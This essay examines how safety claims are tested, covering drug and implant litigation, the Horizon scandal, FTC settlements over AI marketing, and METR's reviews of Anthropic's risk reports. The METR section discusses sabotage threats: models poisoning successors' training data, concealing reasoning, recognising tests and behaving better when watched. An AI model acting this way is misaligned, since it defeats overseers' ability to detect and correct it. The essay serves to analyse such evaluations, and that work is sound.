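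The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version, published for comment in August 2025, would have held machine-generated evidence to the standards of Rule 702 even if no expert presented it. Some critics thought courts didn't have this problem yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that it was already arising in criminal cases. Many found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

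The committee's revised draft from May 2026 covers only artificial intelligence. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can show that the system rarely makes mistakes. In its notes, the committee also tells judges to consider whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether the opposing party can access it.

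Even if the judge admits the evidence, lawyers can't question a program, as they would a human expert, about how it reached a conclusion and what would change that conclusion. They can still look for inconsistent outputs or call their own expert to criticise the program. The committee therefore suggests that judges warn juries not to trust evidence just because a machine produced it.

Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft for comment until it had consulted experts in technology and law. As a result, no version could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

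### Bendectin

More than 30 million women took Bendectin between the 1950s and 1983. About 3% of babies have a major birth defect, so roughly 900,000 of these women's babies would have had one even if the drug were harmless. Many parents suspected the drug, and about 2,000 sued. An advisory panel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had examined the drug in 1980 and found no clear evidence that it caused birth defects, though the panel could not rule out a small risk.

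In 1983, a jury in Washington, D.C. awarded one family $750,000 in a lawsuit over Bendectin. Shortly afterwards, Merrell Dow stopped making the drug, blaming the cost of lawsuits and insurance. In 1985, a jury in Cincinnati found for the company in a trial that covered more than 800 lawsuits. Some later juries awarded other families millions, but judges overturned nearly all of those verdicts.

Kutcher and colleagues reported in 2003 that when women stopped taking Bendectin, the rate of birth defects did not fall, but the rate of hospitalization for severe nausea in pregnancy doubled. One of the researchers had been Merrell Dow's expert in *Daubert*, but the FDA also came to regard the drug as safe. It found in 1999 that Merrell Dow had not withdrawn Bendectin for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and in 2013 it approved a pill with the same active ingredients.

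Most of the final court decisions were therefore right, but they came too late to keep Bendectin on the market. The claim that it was safe had been too expensive to defend, and American women went without an approved treatment for morning sickness for 30 years.

### Silicone breast implants

Companies had sold silicone breast implants since the 1960s without having to prove to the FDA that they were safe. By the 1980s, some women with implants had developed autoimmune diseases, and they sued. In December 1991, a San Francisco jury ordered the manufacturer Dow Corning to pay Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million. Internal documents from the lawsuits showed that the company's staff had worried about leaks and the lack of safety research. Some of these documents had come out in a 1984 case, but a court order kept them secret for years.

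In 1992, the FDA restricted the implants mainly to women who needed reconstructive surgery and agreed to take part in studies. It did so because the manufacturers had failed to prove the implants safe, not because it had found that they caused disease. The burden of proof therefore mattered as much as the lawsuits did.

Little good research existed on the question until 1994, when doctors at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 who didn't. Five women with implants and ten without developed one of the diseases in question, about 0.7% of each group. The study was too small to rule out even a doubling of the risk, but larger studies also found no substantial increase. By then the manufacturers had agreed to a settlement of more than $4 billion, which later collapsed, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

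Judge Sam Pointer, who coordinated the federal lawsuits over silicone implants, appointed four neutral specialists in immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology in 1996 to examine the evidence. Lawyers for both sides could submit evidence and question them. In 1998, the specialists reported that the research did not show that the implants caused immune disease. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, reached the same conclusion in 1999, although it found that implants often ruptured or caused painful hardening. In 2006, the FDA let two manufacturers return to the general market on the condition that they carry out large follow-up studies.

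The panel's work shows that a court can get good scientific advice, but it took more than two years and came after most of the damage to Dow Corning. The panel also answered a limited question, and it would have been wrong to conclude from its report that implants were safe in general. In 2011, the FDA warned that breast implants might be linked to a rare cancer of the immune system, and later evidence tied the cancer mainly to textured implants.

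Jasanoff and Perese (2004), in *Welfare State or Welfare Court*, explain that in much of Europe the judge normally decides what expertise a case needs and appoints neutral experts. This costs less than a contest between hired experts. Jasanoff and Perese also point out that American manufacturers and plaintiffs disagree about where bad science comes from. Manufacturers complain of "junk science" in court, while plaintiffs point to research the tobacco industry funded to make smoking look harmless. A neutral panel can weigh the published studies, but it may not discover that a company has hidden an unfavourable one.

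### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The following year, a trial of about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. But in March 2000, its head of research had emailed colleagues that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and that the way the drug worked caused them. The public learned of this email only in 2004, after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx.

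The published report of the trial counted 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx, compared with four on naproxen. Lawsuits also brought out a memo showing that Merck employees who had helped write the report knew of three more on Vioxx before it was published. Merck replied that these had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis. It had given the full figures to the FDA, so the memo was mainly evidence about what Merck had told doctors.

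Psaty and Kronmal, who had consulted for plaintiffs, used court documents to examine two other trials, in which Merck gave Vioxx to people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. They reported in 2008 that Merck's own April 2001 analysis had found nearly three times as many deaths with Vioxx as with a placebo (34 against 12, in groups of almost equal size). The company did not promptly give this analysis to the FDA, and the figures it submitted made the difference look smaller. Merck denied misleading anyone and said that the deaths had no pattern that pointed to the drug.

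Discovery therefore revealed evidence that neither the FDA nor the public had seen, but it did not take the drug off the market. Merck itself withdrew it in September 2004, after another of the company's trials found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. By then, millions of people had taken it.

The Vioxx verdicts were a poor guide to the drug's safety. In 2005, a Texas jury awarded one widow $253 million, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because she had not proved that Vioxx caused her husband's death. Merck, the manufacturer, won most of the trials before it agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle the remaining claims, without admitting fault. A drug can double the risk of heart attacks across thousands of patients even if no one can prove that it caused any particular heart attack.

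### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, Britain's Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system from the company now called Fujitsu. It calculated how much money each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster who ran it, and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. But the shortfall was often an error in Horizon. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions.

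These cases were adversarial, and the accused had a strong reason to prove Horizon unreliable. But English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal case had to show that the system was working properly. Just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon, Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law.

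Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that a defendant can challenge the presumption with only modest evidence of a fault, after which the prosecution has to prove that the system was reliable. But *Briefing presumption that computers are reliable* describes the challenge as often insurmountable in practice when a large institution runs the system. A subpostmaster could see that the money didn't add up, but only Fujitsu and the Post Office had the records that might explain why.

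Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, argued in a civil case that Horizon had wrongly shown a shortfall of about £26,000 at his branch. He couldn't afford a lawyer, so he represented himself. He lost in 2007, and the judge ordered him to pay the shortfall and £321,000 towards the Post Office's legal costs, which bankrupted him.

Seema Misra was convicted even though she had her own expert. The Post Office accused her of stealing £74,000 from her branch. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, asked repeatedly for more data but could only suggest ways Horizon might have failed. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. In 2010, the jury convicted Misra and the judge sent her to prison. Three years later, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had known about bugs in Horizon that he had not mentioned in court cases. Jenkins has denied deliberately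 misleading anyone, and told a public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him.

Many other defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, so no court tested the evidence against them. When an expert did find fault with Horizon, it did little to help other subpostmasters. In an early civil case, Jason Coyne, the expert both sides had appointed, reported that the system at Julie Wolstenholme's branch was clearly defective. The Post Office settled with her in 2004 and went on prosecuting others.

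The contest became more equal when 555 people, led by former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued together. Losers in English civil cases usually pay the winner's costs, a rule that Jasanoff and Perese describe as a barrier even to legitimate claims. Investors financed the group's case in return for a share of any winnings. The group hired Coyne as its expert and obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over.

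In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu's staff could also change those accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Post Office had agreed to pay £57.75 million just before the judgment, but most of it went on legal and funding costs, leaving claimants about £20,000 each on average. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more in 2024.

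Hundreds of prosecutions had relied on the same software before the group lawsuit showed that it was unreliable. Unlike the earlier defendants, the group had money, an expert and access to Fujitsu's records. Shin's model helps to explain why the earlier contests failed. In that model, an arbitrator should place the burden of proof on the side that could most easily meet it, but the presumption placed it on people who had no access to the system. However, the legal commentator David Allen Green cautions in *Computer says guilty* (2023) that explaining the rules should not limit the blame that falls on the Post Office's managers and lawyers, or on Fujitsu.

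### Will English courts stop trusting computers?

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. The UK government's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* acknowledged that the Horizon scandal had shown the presumption's limitations. The consultation closed that April, and the public inquiry into Horizon published the first volume of its final report in July. The presumption still applied when the Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* later called for urgent reform.

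The main argument for the presumption is that it saves time. Computers produce much of the evidence in modern trials, and most of it is probably accurate. If prosecutors had to prove that every device was working, a defendant with no real reason to doubt a phone record could delay a trial by demanding that proof. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that the ministry was worried about such delays.

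But a defendant can't produce evidence of a bug without seeing the records that would reveal it. Courts could keep the presumption for routine evidence and still require an organisation to hand over its error logs when its case depends on its own software. With those logs, Misra's expert could have looked for the bugs before she went to prison.

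## What happens to a safety claim when a regulator settles?

The Post Office settled with the subpostmasters just before the judge ruled on Horizon, but the judge issued the ruling anyway, which is unusual. In 2024 and 2025, American regulators settled with four companies they had accused of exaggerating what their AI products could do. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarises hospital patients' records, Evolv sold weapons scanners, IntelliVision sold facial recognition, and Workado sold a detector of AI-written text. All four accepted limits on their advertising without admitting wrongdoing, and no court decided whether their claims were true. Tesla's recall of Autopilot ended similarly, with new software and no agreement about the facts.

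### How is a settlement reached?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising in the United States. Its staff investigate a company and draft a complaint. According to the FTC's *Decision and Order* for IntelliVision, staff showed the company the draft, and the two sides then signed an agreement in which IntelliVision "neither admits nor denies" the allegations. The commissioners vote on such agreements. The *Decision and Order* for Workado records that the commissioners found "reason to believe" the company had broken the law. That is the standard for making an accusation, so they didn't have to decide whether the accusation was true.

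The public then has 30 days to comment, after which the FTC can finalise the agreement or withdraw from it. The FTC received no comments on IntelliVision and finalised the order by five votes to none.

The FTC took Evolv to federal court instead, but the two sides had already agreed on the outcome. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) includes the signatures of Evolv's executives, dated 23 September 2024. The FTC's lawyers signed on 26 November, and a judge approved the order nine days later.

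Texas used a third method with Pieces, an assurance of voluntary compliance. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* section, a court must approve the assurance, which does not count as an admission. If the company later breaks its promises, the breach counts as proof of a violation unless the company rebuts it. Customers keep their own right to sue, and the state can reopen the matter at any time.

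Each settlement mainly bans claims the company can't support. Evolv must have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about its scanners' performance, which means objective work by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. That is close to the test many American judges applied to scientific evidence before *Daubert*. But the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for such evidence are still developing for AI. A company and a regulator could agree to an order and still disagree about which tests would satisfy it.

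Most settlements also include duties to report, keep records or tell customers. Evolv had to send the FTC a sworn report after a year and must keep certain records for a decade. The FTC can question Evolv's staff under oath and demand documents without going back to court. It therefore keeps a power similar to discovery, although it does not have to publish what it finds.

The settlements bind companies for very different periods. Evolv's ban on unsupported claims is permanent, while IntelliVision's order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. Pieces's assurance lasts five years, and the company says Texas can cancel it after one year.

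Neither Pieces nor Evolv paid a penalty, but that doesn't reliably indicate how strong the evidence was. Texas could have sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The FTC had less choice, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the law it used against Evolv doesn't allow it to recover money.

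The settlement did give some schools the right to cancel their contracts with Evolv. This covered schools that had signed up between April 2022 and June 2023, except those that had first run a trial of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more scanners. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the FTC had no power to rewrite contracts.

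### Which words had to go?

Workado advertised that its detector could tell human writing from AI writing with more than 98% accuracy across all types of text. The FTC cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), the complaint alleged that Workado had trained the detector only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, though it had advertised a much wider range. Workado can still advertise a detector for academic writing if it has evidence that the detector works.

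The FTC challenged four of IntelliVision's claims, and the evidence against them differed. The company said it had trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that it used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. IntelliVision also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but its algorithms were outside the top 100 on one measure in public tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* adds that they came 74th and 95th in categories of another NIST test. Those rankings are better but give little support to the accuracy claim.

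The FTC called those two claims false or misleading. It was more cautious about the others, that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and that a photo or video could not fool it, alleging that they were false, misleading *or unsubstantiated*. Even a true claim is unsubstantiated if the company has no evidence for it when making it. No test could prove that a photo will never fool the software, though a single photo that did would disprove the claim.

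The word "bias" was a further problem because people disagree about its meaning. In NIST's results, the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that unequal error rates are not necessarily the best definition of bias, and that the FTC was not choosing one. But since IntelliVision had not defined the word either, it had to support every meaning a reasonable customer might give it. By that reasoning, a company that promises fewer than one "dangerous" dose in 2,000 should explain what it counts as dangerous or be ready to defend the broadest reasonable reading.

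| Company | Words that had to go, unless the company could support them | What could stay |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces | A "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, without a clear definition and method | An accurate error rate, published with its definition and the method of calculation |
| Evolv | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items; tested by a "fully independent" third party | Detection rates, false alarm rates and comparisons with metal detectors that reliable evidence supports |
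| IntelliVision | "Zero gender or racial bias"; "cannot be fooled"; trained on millions of faces; among the most accurate on the market | Results of competent testing, including differences between groups |
| Workado | 98% accurate on all types of text | An accuracy figure for the kinds of text it has evidence about |

None of these settlements required the company to improve its product. Workado could comply by deleting a number from its website, whereas EDF and Areva had to add a third protection system when HSE objected to the EPR's reliability figures.

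### How independent was Evolv's testing?

Evolv's scanners are meant to find guns and knives without making people empty their pockets. The company advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi, as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". The complaint alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences.

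According to NBC Chicago, Evolv released a 25-page version of the report in 2022 that showed the scanner doing fairly well in a test at a stadium in Ohio. A 52-page version, which the company withheld, showed that the scanner detected most guns but only 58% of knives, and missed some very small handguns. The longer version became public because somebody answering a records request mistakenly sent it to IPVM, a firm that reports on security equipment.

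The settlement bars Evolv from misleading customers about its testing, but it does not require the company to publish the full report. Anyone who wanted to know how many knives the scanners missed had to rely on that mistake.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) reports that after settling, Evolv disagreed with the allegations but said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". This is hard to reconcile with the complaint. According to Ferguson's statement on the case, the complaint alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings, and that at higher settings the false alarm rate rose as high as 50%. At that rate, a school with 1,000 unarmed pupils would have to stop about 500 of them every morning. A trial might have determined whether Evolv's description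 or the complaint's was fairer.

### Could Pieces have known its error rate?

Pieces's software drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The company claimed that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contained a severe hallucination, meaning a serious false or misleading statement. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General's Office said its investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate", but gave no figure of its own.

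Even if it found no severe errors, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 notes to claim with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe errors in 300,000 notes would be 0.99999^300,000, or about 5%. This is an example of the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

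One severe error in the sample would raise the requirement to about 474,000 notes, and two would raise it to about 630,000. Even software that averaged one severe error per 200,000 notes, half the claimed rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 notes without one.

If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Clinicians also miss errors, and if they caught only 80% of the severe ones, they would have to check 375,000 summaries.

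Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces' software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, 18 times as many as the test would need. At the claimed rate, fewer than 54 of them should contain a severe error. But checking a summary takes much more work than producing one. A claim of fewer than one severe error in 1,000 would require only 3,000 notes with no severe errors, which would take 250 hours to check. That claim might have been reassuring enough for a hospital.

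Refuting the original claim would have been far easier than proving it. If the true rate were one in 100,000 or lower, the chance of finding two severe errors in 10,000 notes would be less than 0.5%. An opponent with access to the hospitals' records could have tried to find them in a few months.

The result would also depend on what counts as severe. If reviewers found ten severe errors in 300,000 notes, the software would fail badly, but it would pass if the company reclassified all ten as moderate. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that no industry-wide system exists for classifying these errors, and that its own figure was accurate. It also complained that the attorney general's press release had misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention safety. Texas did not make Pieces withdraw the figure, but required it to explain what its metrics mean and how it calculates them, and to tell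 customers about known risks and limitations. Those disclosures would help a hospital ask better questions, but they would not replace checking the notes.

### Does settling mean the claim was false?

A company with a true claim may settle because proving it would cost more than changing an advertisement. Suppose half of the companies that a regulator accuses have made false claims. If 95% of those companies settle, and so do 80% of the companies with true claims, a claim that ends in a settlement has a 54% chance of being false. That is barely above the original 50%, so the settlement is very weak evidence that the claim was false. If settling were so burdensome that only 30% of the companies with true claims did it, the chance would be 76%.

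Pieces paid no penalty when it settled, and it promised disclosures that an honest company could make anyway, so its decision to settle is very weak evidence that its claimed error rate was wrong. The attorney general's finding is stronger evidence, but how much stronger is hard to judge without seeing the error counts behind it.

The evidence published alongside a settlement can be much more informative than the settlement itself. IntelliVision's and Workado's claims would look false even if the companies had not settled. Anyone can look up IntelliVision's results on NIST's website. Workado's detector scored 53%, and a detector that was right 98% of the time would have practically no chance of scoring that low on even 100 representative texts.

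### Is a quick correction worth an unfinished inquiry?

The best argument for settlements is that customers get a correction while they can still use it. Jean Bookout's crash was in 2007, and the jury reached its verdict in 2013. The FTC announced its complaint and proposed order against Workado in April 2025 and finalized the order by August. The order required Workado to email eligible customers about the settlement. Regulators' settlements are also public, whereas the terms of private settlements, like those that ended some lawsuits over chatbots, can stay secret.

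A settlement can still come late. IntelliVision had advertised its software as free of racial bias for about five years before the FTC acted. A settlement also ends the inquiry before a court can test the evidence. At trial, Texas could have made Pieces explain under oath how many notes it had checked, who checked them and how they decided which errors were severe. Pieces could have cross-examined the state's experts and might have cleared its name.

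Settlements need a credible threat behind them, as does the persuasion that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Mufarrige (2026), the FTC's director of consumer protection, said in a March speech that the agency does "not hesitate to litigate" when it can't get a satisfactory settlement. But litigation takes staff and money, so the agency can't take every doubtful claim to court.

The FTC continued to settle cases over AI marketing in 2026, but the best-known ones had little to do with safety. In January it resolved a case against Growth Cave, which the law firm DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) presents as evidence of the agency's continued interest in AI marketing claims. CFO Dive reports that Air AI, accused of misleading small businesses about what they could earn, accepted an $18 million judgment but will pay only $50,000 because it can't afford the rest.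 In August, the FTC finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two partners over "Active Listening", a supposed AI system for targeting advertisements using people's conversations (PPC Land, *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a deliberate policy of pursuing false statements about AI products while doing less about what the products can do.

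#### The Rytr reversal

The FTC has already cancelled one settlement under that policy. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could generate customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC accused it of giving people the means to deceive shoppers, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the service. The commissioners approved the order that December, with Ferguson and Holyoak dissenting. A year later, after Ferguson had become chairman, the FTC cancelled the order.

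The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites no new evidence about the product. In it, the FTC argues that the original complaint never described a violation of the law, since it did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr, and that the original order therefore burdened innovation for no benefit. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had told the agency to review all its past orders for such burdens. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the first one the agency cancelled under the plan. Rytr consented, so neither party had a reason to defend the original order.

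Because the case had settled, no judge had ruled on which of the two sets of commissioners was right about the law. If a court had upheld the complaint, the FTC would have found it harder to declare a year later that there had been no violation.

The reversal doesn't mean that the other settlements are about to collapse. The FTC's case against Rytr was about what customers might do with its product, whereas the cases against Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado were about the companies' own claims. Ferguson supported the Evolv and IntelliVision settlements, and when the FTC cancelled Rytr's order, it promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive customers about what their AI can do. Evolv's settlement is also harder to undo because it is a court order. The FTC can reopen its own orders by a vote, but would have to ask a judge to change Evolv's.

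## How have AI safety claims fared under cooperative review?

Texas and the FTC investigated companies without being invited, but some AI developers invite outside reviewers, show them private evidence and let them publish their conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has carried out several such reviews of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that a particular catastrophic risk was low. But in May it found that Anthropic's report didn't establish this, and in November it thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed a warning threshold that the company had said they hadn't yet reached.

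METR has no power to delay a model. It can only publish its views, and for some of these reviews it needed Anthropic's permission to do so.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports work much like safety cases, and their main conclusions are judgements of overall risk. The first covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It relied on three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

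METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates 16 of Anthropic's claims separately. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, on hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 would need to write down its reasoning to carry out a deception, and that people would notice. METR replied that a model might act on bad motives by something like instinct, and might recognise a test without writing that it had. METR still accepted the conclusion because it considered this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities.

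METR saw much more than the published report. Anthropic gave it the unredacted version, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and sample data from earlier tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not directly rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. This matters because developers read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model penalised in training for revealing them may learn to leave them out.

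Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. NASA's engineers seem to have received a wrong answer about the Camry's memory check and never learned that it was wrong. METR avoided the same mistake because it asked a second question and Anthropic was willing to correct itself.

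METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

The review took about ten weeks, and both documents changed during that time. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version lists three and nine. Anthropic had addressed many of the original points, although METR added some new ones.

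#### When the conclusion is right but the argument isn't

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that they might have missed more, and the model might have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested.

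METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The strength of this evidence depends on the risk. If there is an even chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, then six weeks without a catastrophe only lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to 49.7%. Those weeks are stronger evidence that the model doesn't cause frequent small incidents or have dramatic abilities that testing missed.

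The May 2026 review was the most critical. Anthropic had claimed very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and badly framed, and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

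A single answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 15 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, and all 15 say no. With 95% confidence, the share of all staff who would say yes is below about 18%. If one of the 15 actually left the question blank and would have said yes, the limit rises to about 28%.

METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

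METR's acceptance differs from the kind a nuclear vendor needs. HSE rejected the EPR's reliability figures because EDF and Areva couldn't support them, and it didn't look for other reasons to believe them. METR judged both whether the claim was true and whether Anthropic had shown it. That is more useful to someone who wants to know the risk, but it puts less pressure on the developer to produce a good argument, especially when the model is already on sale.

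For both Opus 4.6 reports, METR published one review of the version it first received and another of a revised version, and recommended that readers use the first review. A reviewer who published only a verdict on the final text would leave no record of what the developer originally got wrong.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR could see | Verdict | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, staff | Agreed, with reservations about two supporting claims | Anthropic checked the text under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing |
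| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report and other private material | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | METR reviewed both the original and a revised report |
| May 2026 | Risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | The report and some private material | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | METR reviewed both the original and a revised report |
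| November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research is low | Private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Agreed, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold | Anthropic could redact private information; METR could disclose that it had |

METR also published a lighter review in October 2026 of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), where the company argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording and improved part of its method in response to the company's comments,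 but did not change its conclusions.

A developer's veto can affect what a reviewer writes even if it is never used, because the reviewer knows about it from the start. The veto also makes the published record harder to interpret, because readers may never learn that a damning review was written if the developer blocks it.

### What did deeper access buy?

METR's November work was larger. Its staff spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data.

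In mid-October, Anthropic announced new terms for its evaluators, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, for the French technology site Clubic, that there were six evaluators and that Anthropic had given up any veto over their conclusions.

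METR had wide but limited access for the November study. It saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing and staff, and forecasts for a future model. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), but the access still exceeded METR's expectations.

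Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Its main public evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

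Someone without inside access could easily have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic produced Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. METR could also rule out one obvious explanation, that Anthropic had simply started adding computing power faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident about this.

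#### What did it cost?

The drawback is that few people can check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

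Some of the redactions removed the most important steps in the argument. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the public version omits METR's reasons. Cotra works at METR, but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the full text. According to Mowshowitz, the public version also omits the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. METR found no clear obstacle, but readers can't check the analysis behind that finding.

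Public evidence alone can't settle the question. When METR included models from every developer in the index, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR had private data that could help it choose between these explanations, but everyone else has to decide how much to trust METR. Brinsa reports that the evaluators wrote that readers would have to rely on their judgement "much more than would be ideal".

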